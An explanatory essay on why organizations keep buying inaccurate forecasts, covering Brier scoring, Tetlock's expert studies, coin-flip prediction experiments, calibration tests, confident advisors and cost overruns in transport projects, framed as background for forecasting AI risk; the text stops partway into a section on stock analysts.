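# Why organizations buy inaccurate forecasts, and what this means for forecasting AI risk

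## The puzzle of bad forecasts that keep selling

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, ideally with a probability and a date. Companies and governments buy forecasts of sales, elections, wars, exchange rates and the weather from consultants, academics, banks and their own staff. Researchers who score such forecasts often find them little better than guesswork, yet the buyers seldom check their accuracy and keep buying. Most explanations from economists and psychologists share the idea that forecasts are useful to buyers for reasons besides prediction. This matters more now that AI companies and governments make and commission forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and what harm they may cause, because an organization that can manage without accurate forecasts may well not get them.

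### The general's weather forecasts

The best-known case comes from the Second World War. Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces, in a group that mainly forecast the number of rainy days in combat areas a month ahead. His former student Ross Starr tells the story in the biographical article *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*. The group's young statisticians tested the forecasting methods against a simple rule and found them not significantly more reliable. The rule, according to *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), the opening chapter of a volume in Arrow's honor, was the historical average for the date. The junior officers sent the general a memo suggesting that he disband the group. The general kept it, and six months later his secretary replied that he knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

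Arrow's own version is a little different. In an essay quoted in *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (Syll, 2014), he writes that the forecasters themselves accepted the bad result and asked to stop. The reply, which Arrow gives only "approximately", was that the commanding general was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but needed them "for planning purposes". The writer Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), say that Arrow made the discovery and warned his superiors by himself. An oral history summarized in the National WWII Museum's *Early Life* supports part of this, since Arrow recalled that he never made forecasts but did work on verifying them.

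Nobody in these accounts produces the letter, so its exact wording is weak evidence. But in every version, statisticians ran the comparison, the forecasts failed it, and a superior who knew this kept ordering them. This is odd because the historical averages would have given the planners an equally good number for free.

### Scoring a forecast

Showing that a forecast is no better than chance requires a score and something to compare it with. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities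 they believe.

If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the listener nothing beyond the historical average. Each rainy day adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the total and each dry day adds 0.3² = 0.09, for an average score of 0.21, where lower is better. A more skilled forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.15. A third forecaster has the same information but says "certain" instead of 60% and "impossible" instead of 10%. This forecaster is wrong on 22 days, each of which adds 1 to the total, and scores 0.22. Because of this overconfidence, the listener would do slightly better with the historical average.

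The almanac is the baseline here, and a forecaster shows skill only by beating it. A score means little without that comparison. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, anyone who says 1% every day scores about 0.01, so a score of 0.15 there would be very poor.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock ran the best-known test of this kind and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 experts whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, with 12 years' experience on average, and collected their predictions over almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration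 and for discrimination, meaning how far an expert gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The figure of 82,361 in a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* probably counts the three outcomes of each question separately.

Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with those of a hypothetical dart-throwing chimpanzee, which would give each of three outcomes an equal chance. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat the experts and both baselines. Neither long experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made the experts more accurate. They were also overconfident. According to the *Superforecasting*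 review, about 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not.

Experts' accuracy did depend on how they thought. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves "foxes". The hedgehogs lost to the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Yet the foxes did not seem to be more in demand. The critic Louis Menand, quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, reports Tetlock's claim that the better known and more often quoted the experts were, the less reliable their guesses.

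The experts in the study did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, so people go too far when they cite it as proof that experts know nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that asking hard questions with only three permitted answers makes the chimp's random guesses look better, because it rules out absurd answers such as growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts the point but thinks the extrapolation rule is a fairer comparison than the chimp, and the experts still did worse than that rule. Tetlock and colleagues themselves raise a further limitation, which is that the experts answered anonymously and had no reward for being right, so the study measured how well they usually forecast rather than how well they could.

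A later tournament gave a better idea of what is possible. From 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programs compete on more than 200 questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts outdid the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, Tetlock and colleagues report. Training brought about 10%, working in teams or prediction markets another 10% or so, and better statistics for pooling the answers a further 35%. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own, and these held their lead the next year, which they would not have done had they merely been lucky. (Scores from this tournament look high because the organizers used Brier's original formula, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good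 Judgment Project* notes. That formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and so doubles every number.)

A bad forecast is not always a bad purchase, because some things cannot be forecast. The finance professor John Cochrane made this point in reply to Gardner and Tetlock. If anyone could tell that the stock market would rise tomorrow, people would buy today, and the price would rise at once until tomorrow's direction was again unpredictable. Danzig (2011), in *Driving in the Dark*, argued that in national security the demand for prediction will consistently exceed the ability to predict. When no better forecast exists, buyers can be faulted for believing the one they have, but hardly for failing to replace it.

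### When accuracy is worth paying for

A better forecast may be worth nothing to a particular buyer because it wouldn't change the buyer's decision. For example, a precaution that costs $10 and averts a $100 loss is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%. A buyer who already puts that probability at 30% will take the precaution, and will still take it if a forecaster with better evidence raises the estimate to 50%. The forecast is worth money to this buyer only if it has some chance of lowering the estimate below 10%.

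The skilled rain forecaster from the earlier example shows that the same forecast can be worthless to one buyer and valuable to another. Suppose the loss of 100 is damage from rain. The forecaster says either 60% or 10%, never less, so a buyer whose precaution costs 10 can't save money by skipping it and gains nothing from an improvement in the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. A buyer whose precaution costs 30 and who relies on the historical average expects to lose 30 a day with or without the precaution. With the forecast, this buyer pays 30 on the 40 days in 100 marked 60% and skips the precaution on the 60 days marked 10%, when the expected loss is only 10. The average expense falls to 18 a day, so this buyer should be willing to pay up to 12 a day for the forecast.

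In *Forecasting and Planning* (1981), Hogarth and Makridakis urged organizations to use this calculation, the value of information, more. It should also make critics cautious, because an outsider who sees a firm ignore a better forecast seldom knows the firm's break-even point.

### The puzzle and its rival explanations

Forecasts are often wrong, and the puzzle is why buyers don't choose more accurate ones when they could get them at little cost.

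Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the puzzle in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011). He had tried to sell firms internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts on things like sales and completion dates and the price serves as a probability. The firms usually did not dispute that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but they usually weren't interested. This is the account of a seller whose product was turned down, and the firms may have agreed with him only to be polite. Hanson's other examples do not depend on his own product, though some are hearsay. He reports that television stations do not usually pick weather forecasters for their accuracy, and that a large media firm in Washington dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers did not care.

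Hanson thinks either accurate forecasts are harder to produce than they seem, or they benefit the buyer less. On the first possibility, Hanson only briefly suggests that thinking about any time but the present is harder than people like to admit. Most of the essay is about the second. Pundits entertain their readers and give them someone impressive to quote. Universities reward academics much more for mastering difficult tools than for being right. Managers have to inspire staff and hold together the coalition behind a project, and after a failure they do not want a record showing that respected colleagues had doubts. For these people, an accurate forecast may be of little use, or even a threat. Thirty years earlier, Hogarth and Makridakis had similarly said that forecasting and planning serve both open and hidden functions, which often conflict.

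Explanations of this sort can attribute any refusal to some hidden benefit, so they are useful only if different benefits lead to different behavior. The table lists the behavior we would expect under each benefit, based on deduction rather than empirical findings.

| Why the buyer keeps the forecast | Secrecy | Checking of track records | Direction of error | Response to a cheaper, better forecast |
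|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy would change no decision | None needed | Only where a decision is close | None in particular | Indifference, until a decision turns on it |
| Buyer cannot judge skill | Sellers hide poor records; buyers would like to see them | Rare, but welcome once easy | Too confident | Takes it once the proof is plain |
| Forecast shows competence | Forecast on display, record out of sight | Unwelcome | Too confident and too elaborate | Refuses it if the source lacks prestige |
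| Forecast wins approval for a project | Unfavorable estimates stay private | Unwelcome, above all before the decision | Costs too low, benefits too high | Refuses it if it endangers the project |
| Forecast spreads blame | Forecast on file, doubts off the record | Buyer checks credentials, not results | Toward what other forecasters say | Refuses it unless the source is as respectable |
| Forecast gives planners a common number | None; everyone must see the number | Little interest | None in particular, but slow to change | Takes it if everyone can switch together |

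An organization, or even one person, can have several of these motives at once. But a motive isn't proof that a particular forecast is wrong. A manager who wants a project approved may quote a low cost that turns out to be correct, which can be checked only against the final cost.

Arrow's story fits the last row best. The general's office admitted in writing that the forecasts were no good, which people protecting a reputation or a pet project would be unlikely to do. But the fit is loose, because in all of the accounts the officers proposed only to stop forecasting and offered the general nothing in place of the forecasts. If they had proposed to send out the historical averages every month under the same letterhead, the reply would have shown whether the planners needed only a number or somebody needed a forecasting group.

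## Buyers who cannot tell skill from luck or confidence

The simplest explanation is that buyers want accurate forecasts but cannot recognize them. A firm that hires a forecaster often has little to judge by except a few past successes and how sure the forecaster sounds. The successes may be due to luck, and people can sound sure without knowing much.

### Lucky streaks

If 1,000 people each guess five coin flips, about 31 will get all five right, since the chance of doing so is 1 in 32. A buyer who meets one of the 31 and doesn't hear about the other 969 will easily mistake luck for skill.

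Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested whether such a streak would persuade people to pay for predictions of coin flips. They had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet tokens, worth real money at the end, on five flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped in every round, so that nobody would suspect a loaded coin. Each student also had five numbered envelopes containing predictions, one for each round. In each round they could pay 10 tokens, out of a starting 100 in Thailand or 300 in Singapore, to open the envelope before betting, or open it free after the flip. The experimenters had split the predictions between heads and tails, so however the coin landed, about half the students saw a correct first prediction, about a quarter saw two correct ones in a row, and so on. After four flips, 23 students had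 seen only correct predictions.

Powdthavee and Riyanto set aside the 55 students who bought a prediction before the first flip, because they may have believed in the envelopes from the start. Among the others, about 9% of those whose first prediction was right bought the second, and 43% of those with four correct predictions bought the fifth, though the 43% is rough because it comes from at most 23 people. Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen a mixture of right and wrong predictions bought. Buyers also placed larger bets than non-buyers. Students who did well on a probability test responded to streaks as strongly as the rest.

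Paying for the envelopes may also have been somewhat reasonable. The students knew that the coins were fair, but they did not know how the experimenters had produced the predictions. Suppose a student initially sees a 5% chance that a trick makes the predictions always right. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with the trick as without it, so the student should now put the chance of a trick at about 46%. The next prediction is then worth its price to anyone who plans to bet more than about 22 tokens. Powdthavee and Riyanto could not rule out such reasoning, but when they asked the Singapore students why they had bought, those who had seen long streaks of correct predictions mostly mentioned past accuracy and not a trick.

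*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) reports a later experiment that tested this directly, with 750 students in Singapore and a preregistered analysis plan. One group repeated the original experiment, and 22% bought after two correct predictions, 27% after three and 36% after four. Another group saw a diagram, before any betting, of how the experimenters had split the predictions. In that group, 12% bought after three correct predictions and 16% after four, and the estimated effect of a streak of three fell from 18 percentage points to about zero. So most of the error seems to come from not knowing about the other envelopes, which had contained wrong predictions.

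The remedy was less effective when students gave their 10 tokens to a charity instead of the experimenters. After four correct predictions, 90% of those who had not seen the diagram donated to open the last envelope, compared with 45% of those who had. The researchers suspect that people hoped a good deed would prolong their luck. But only 44 students in the whole experiment saw four correct predictions, about 11 in each group, so these percentages could easily be far off.

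Investment firms can use funds the way the experimenters used envelopes. Powdthavee and Riyanto point out that a firm could fill many funds with randomly chosen stocks and then advertise the ones that happened to do well. To recognize the results as luck, customers would need to know about the other funds, and the firm has no reason to tell them.

### How many forecasts it takes

A longer track record makes luck a less likely explanation, but the record has to be longer than most people would guess. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and in the long run one has an average Brier score of 0.18 and the other 0.20. On a single question the difference between their scores may be much larger than 0.02 and may favor either of them. Assume that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15. The buyer wants a test that wrongly declares two equal forecasters unequal only 5% of the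 time, and that detects the real gap 80% of the time. The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 and 0.84 for these two requirements, and the number of resolved questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440.

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.04 would take only about 110. It also depends on the assumed standard deviation. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the standard deviation cannot be larger than the typical difference between the two forecasters' stated probabilities. If those probabilities usually differ by about 10 percentage points instead of 15, 200 questions are enough.

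Few buyers see that many forecasts. A firm that receives one a month from each forecaster, and learns each outcome, would need almost 37 years. After the first year, there would still be about a one in three chance that the worse forecaster had the better score. Larger differences in skill take less time to detect. The skilled rain forecaster in the previous section, who scored 0.15 against 0.21 for the historical average, could demonstrate the advantage in about 95 days if each day's weather were independent of the last. A buyer of daily weather forecasts can therefore learn whom to trust within a season or two, but a buyer of forecasts about wars or recessions may never find out.

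Real questions are rarely independent, which makes skill even harder to detect. Ten forecasts that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence of skill than one. Even with independent questions, a fairly large difference in skill was detectable less than half the time with 100 questions in a simulation from the blog post *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*. Aldous also simulated 100-question tournaments in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) and concluded that they are too short to reveal who is most accurate. He therefore doubted the strategy of promoting each year's top scorers to elite teams, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters.

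The superforecasters kept their lead the following year, however, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, also found that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate. These results are compatible with Aldous's simulations. An organizer who promotes the top 2% of several thousand people will promote some who were merely lucky, but the group will still be much better than average. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend this method to organizers who have the resources for it and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. They add that it's impractical in many settings, for instance when the questions take years to resolve. The method is even less useful to a firm that has to choose between two consultants.

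### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even a buyer with hundreds of resolved forecasts can apply the wrong test. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather. Calibration seems the natural test because checking it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

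*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster plays against an opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to look badly calibrated. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent wins easily by making it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. So the forecaster has to choose partly at random, and the opponent has to set the day's weather without knowing the result of that random choice.

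Now suppose the opponent had to reveal a strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices in it. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day, round it a little and announce it, and over many days the frequencies would match the forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a good answer to any strategy the opponent reveals. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of play makes no difference as long as both players may randomize. So a single randomized forecasting method must do well against every strategy, even one the forecaster has not seen, and this includes whatever the real weather does.

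This is possible because a forecaster can be calibrated and still tell the listener nothing new, as with the historical average in the previous section. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters, and refinement, which is low when a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones well.

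The overconfident forecaster of the previous section, who said "certain" when the chance of rain was 60% and "impossible" when it was 10%, scored 0.22, of which 0.07 was calibration error and 0.15 refinement. A buyer who kept records of how often it rained after each forecast could remove the calibration error by replacing "certain" with 60% and "impossible" with 10%. The corrected forecasts would be as good as the skilled forecaster's. This kind of correction can't help the person who says 50% every day. For this reason, Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise by the whole Brier score rather than by calibration.

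Yet a buyer can't simply set a pass mark for the Brier score, because the best possible score depends on how predictable the events are, which the buyer doesn't know. Other tests have problems too. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can nearly always pass it too. Doing so may require an enormous amount of computation, and few consultants are likely to try, so the practical lesson is only that good calibration is poor evidence of expertise.

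Comparing rival forecasters solves part of the problem. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test of whose forecasts fit the outcomes better will identify that forecaster, unless the other's forecasts are almost the same. But if neither knows the true probabilities, both can produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify a forecaster who does, according to work by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni that Foster and Vohra describe.

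Which forecaster scores better can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts, one better by the Brier score and the other by a different proper scoring rule. Every decision implies its own proper scoring rule, so two buyers with different costs and losses can have good reason to prefer different forecasters.

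### Confident advice

Buyers who can't judge a forecaster by track record may go by the forecaster's confidence instead. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. In one, advisors competed for customers, and in another, each advisor had a single customer. The advisors were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but competition made them exaggerate more. Competition had this effect in the third experiment too, even though some advisors were better than others. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Moore's research reprinted by Crossing Wall Street, describes a typical set-up. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other people after seeing how confident each one was.

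Competition could push advisors to overstate their confidence. If customers pick whoever is most confident, an advisor who is 60% sure and says so loses the sale to one who is equally sure but claims 90%. Advisors with no rivals have less to gain from claiming more confidence than they have.

Customers who can see the errors behave differently. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also used weights and photographs, but with invented advisors, so that confidence and accuracy could be varied separately. The confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure on average and the unconfident ones 30%. The accurate advisors were right on each of the first five photographs and the inaccurate ones were wrong on all five. When participants learned the true weight each time, they gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong, 2.23 against 2.84 for those who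 were wrong but unsure. The advisor's accuracy affected how far participants moved their own estimates toward the advice, but confidence had no significant effect.

In a second experiment with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues gave one group this feedback for free, gave another none, and offered it to a third in exchange for a lottery ticket. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way toward a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way toward an unconfident one's, and the advisor's accuracy made no difference. Participants were also less likely to check a confident advisor. When they had to give up a ticket for feedback, 35% of those with a confident advisor did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. A ticket was a lot to give up, since participants could win at most two per photograph, so many of those who declined may have been sensible.

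The inaccurate advisors in these experiments were also unusually easy to identify. But an advisor who claims to be 95% sure and is right 75% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting five forecasts in a row right, and a client who sees only those five will think the confidence is justified.

Buyers do not necessarily want false certainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the advisor's manner from the content of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of advisors who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, participants disliked it when a confident advisor added "probably". When participants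 had to choose between two advisors, most preferred the one whose advice included the uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that adding a confidence interval generally left participants at least as willing to adopt an advisor's forecast over their own.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little doubt. A forecaster can therefore say "70%, and I have good reasons for that number" without losing most customers. The pressure to exaggerate seems to come mainly from rivals whose exaggerations nobody checks.

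### What ignorance does not explain

These experiments support the idea that many people can't recognize skill but do better when someone makes it easy. The students who saw how the experimenters had split the predictions mostly stopped buying, and participants with free feedback followed the accurate advisors. If buyers' only problem were that they couldn't recognize skill, they would welcome easy ways to check their forecasters.

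Buyers who can't tell which forecaster is best could also average several forecasts. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score. For example, if one forecaster says 60% and another says 20%, and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.64, an average of 0.40, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Some buyers may not average forecasts because they have never heard of doing so, but there must be another reason when a buyer knows about averaging and refuses to use it.

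Some buyers had already seen the evidence on accuracy, including Arrow's general and the firms that turned down Robin Hanson's prediction markets. They would have learned little from better scores or longer track records.

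## Forecasts that show competence or win approval

Buyers who know that a forecast is poor may still use it to convince other people, such as a board, a lender or voters, that they make decisions responsibly, or to persuade them to approve a project. These two uses should lead to different errors. A manager who wants to look responsible can use any forecast from a respectable source, whether it turns out too high or too low, but one seeking approval for a new railway needs a forecast of low costs and many passengers.

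### Reports that nobody reads

In 1981 the organization theorists Martha Feldman and James March published a paper about the odd ways organizations treat information. According to a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), people gather information and don't use it, ask for reports and don't read them, and act before the information they requested arrives.

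Some of the reasons are practical. People can absorb only so much information, and those who collect it often don't have to use it, so they have little reason to collect less. Managers know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome. Organizations also monitor many things that require action only when something goes wrong. For example, a factory may go years without acting on its weekly forecast of electricity use and still have good reason to pay for it.

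Feldman and March thought a less obvious reason might matter more, which is that collecting information makes a manager look competent. Other people usually can't tell whether a manager has made a good decision until the results are in, and even then the results may be due to luck. But they can see whether the manager collected information and consulted experts, which is how they expect a rational person to decide. Collecting more information therefore makes the manager look more competent, even if the manager had already decided.

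*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) had similarly argued that organizations adopt many departments and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they help with the work. A firm without a safety department looks negligent to its workers, its insurers and the courts, while a firm with all the expected departments finds it easier to attract loans and investment. In an example close to forecasting, it argued that once economics had become a profession, it was useful for firms to employ economists, because their statistical analyses made the firm's plans look sound to investors and customers, "though no one may read, understand, or believe" the analyses.

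Following these procedures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organizations separate the procedures from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff do the work as they see fit, and managers rely on good faith instead of inspecting the results. For example, a firm's planning department might publish a five-year sales forecast every January while the sales teams order stock using their own figures. Nobody would compare the official forecast with actual sales, since the comparison would help no one and might embarrass the planners.

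Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government agencies. A manufacturer that relies on a bad forecast of next month's orders soon has too much stock or too little, but a ministry with a bad 20-year forecast may never notice. Meyer and Rowan also thought such organizations judge worth by outside signs, including prizes, endorsements by important people and consultants' standard prices. If so, a cheap forecast from an unknown source would be a poor substitute for an expensive one from a famous firm, even if the cheap one were more accurate. This may be partly why companies turned down Robin Hanson's prediction markets, in which their own employees would have made the forecasts.

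Buyers who mainly want to look competent should be indifferent to accuracy, so their forecasts should not be consistently too high or too low. The forecasts may be accurate, since an accurate forecast impresses an audience just as much as an inaccurate one.

Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often organizations buy forecasts for this reason. An unread report is weak evidence of this motive, because the buyer may have wanted a warning system or may have run out of time to read the report. The market for stock analysts, discussed below, offers stronger evidence, because buyers there could easily check accuracy and didn't.

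### Railways that cost more and carry fewer

Transport projects provide most of the evidence on forecasts that win approval, because researchers can compare the estimate that decision-makers saw with the final result. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compared the estimate available at the time of the decision to build with the construction cost on completion, adjusting for inflation. The final cost was higher in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Overruns averaged 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates did not improve over the 70 years that the data covered.

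*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries. In their first year, the railways carried on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast, so the forecasts were on average 106% too high, or about double the real number. These figures exclude two German railways that did far better than the rest. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 40% and the average overestimate to 65%.

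The road forecasts were also poor, since half missed by more than 20%. But about as many were too low as too high, and actual traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast. Ordinary uncertainty could produce errors like these, whereas the rail errors mostly made the projects look better than they were.

The way governments pay for roads and railways may explain the difference. American cities compete for limited federal money for public transport, so a city that presents honest figures may lose out to one that exaggerates. The federal government distributes most highway money to the states by a formula, so states have less reason to exaggerate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer this only as speculation, and competition for funding can't explain every overrun, because roads also cost more than their estimates.

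### The charge of lying

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying" best explained the low cost estimates. They reasoned that if the causes were technical, such as poor data, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. If planners were honestly too optimistic, the profession would have learned from its mistakes within 70 years. That left economic and political motives. An approved project brings work to engineers and builders and credit to politicians, and the penalties for a low estimate are usually small.

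The most direct evidence comes from interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecasts and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local elected official. Some forecasters gave a more public-spirited reason, saying that a low official estimate would pressure contractors to save money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that low estimates also lead governments to choose the wrong projects, which wastes more money.

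These confessions show that some planners deliberately skewed forecasts, but not how many did. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore did not claim final proof that lying was the main cause. Their argument that lying is the general explanation depends on the claim that honest errors would have balanced out, which is false.

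### How honest estimates become optimistic

Suppose a government wants one new bridge and has three possible sites. The bridge would cost $100 million at any of them, but nobody knows this. Engineers estimate the three costs separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, so the estimates are right on average. The government chooses the site with the lowest estimate. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of estimates, the lowest is $80 million in 19, $100 million in 7 and $120 million in 1. The lowest estimate therefore averages about $87 million, and the bridge will cost on average about $13 million more than the government expects, although nobody lied or was biased toward optimism.

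The same thing happens when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. The page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler, who named the effect in 2006. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best has an average estimated value of 0.85, so the bias is nearly as large as the typical error in a single estimate.

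Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that some bias of this kind arises whenever uncertain estimates have any influence on which projects go ahead. The bias is larger when competition is tougher, and smaller when the best projects are much better than the rest, because random errors are then less likely to change the ranking.

Eliasson and Fosgerau ran a simulation to see how large the bias might be, using 461 projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated and their benefits fell short by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50%, both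 figures rose to about 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size. But real errors may be smaller than the simulated ones. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

Selection can also explain why the estimates did not improve. The engineers in the bridge example are right on average, so they have no bias to correct. The government could still allow for overruns by adding the typical overrun of similar past projects to its budget. This would work equally well if the cause were dishonesty, so the government can budget sensibly without knowing the cause.

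The contrast between rail and road doesn't show whether sponsors understate costs or selection bias makes the chosen projects' estimates too low. If rail projects face more competition for money than road projects do, their sponsors have more reason to understate costs, but selection bias will also be larger. A better test would be to have an independent team estimate the costs of all the candidates before any are chosen. If sponsors understate costs, their estimates should be lower than the team's even for projects that the government later rejects. If selection is the only cause, the two sets of estimates should agree on average across all the candidates, and the sponsors' estimates should be too low on average only for the chosen projects.

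Bias can also arise when planners report the most likely cost. Suppose a tunnel will probably cost $100 million but has a one in five chance of running into bad rock and costing $300 million. The average cost is 0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $300 million = $140 million. A planner who says $100 million will be right four times out of five, but a government that budgets $100 million for each of many such tunnels will overspend by 40%.

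Swedish planners may be doing something like this, according to *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024). The estimated cost of a project rose by almost 60% on average from when it entered the national investment plan to when it was ready for construction. But a minority of projects with enormous increases pulled up the average. The most common change was close to zero, and for half of the projects the estimate rose by 20% or less. Later estimates were much more accurate. The 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4% more than estimated at the government's final go-ahead.

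It therefore matters which estimate the decision-makers relied on. The Swedish government officially decides at the final go-ahead, but it rarely cancels a project that has entered the plan, so in practice it decides using the early estimate. A sponsor who wanted to mislead the government would need a low figure only in the early estimate. Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration, which prepares the estimates, has much reason to mislead anyone, since its budget doesn't depend on individual projects. He works for the agency, so he knows how it operates but is not a neutral judge of its motives. He accepts that outside promoters have reason to exaggerate, and says the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project in the plan before anyone has assessed it in detail.

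Even an honest figure can mislead people who misunderstand it. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares to the public in 1987, its prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel eventually cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the 10% claim deception, because investors would have mistaken a best-case figure for the expected cost. Companies that use forecasts to raise money, as AI companies do, have little reason to correct such misunderstandings.

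### What stock analysts earn money for

Analysts at investment banks forecast companies' earnings and recommend which shares to buy. Pension funds and other large investors use this research and reward the bank by trading through it, which earns the bank commissions. The bank also earns fees from companies when it helps them issue new shares. Companies report their earnings every quarter, and a commercial database records the forecasts, so a bank can easily check which of its analysts are accurate. If banks don't reward these analysts for accuracy, that is unlikely to be because they can't measure it.

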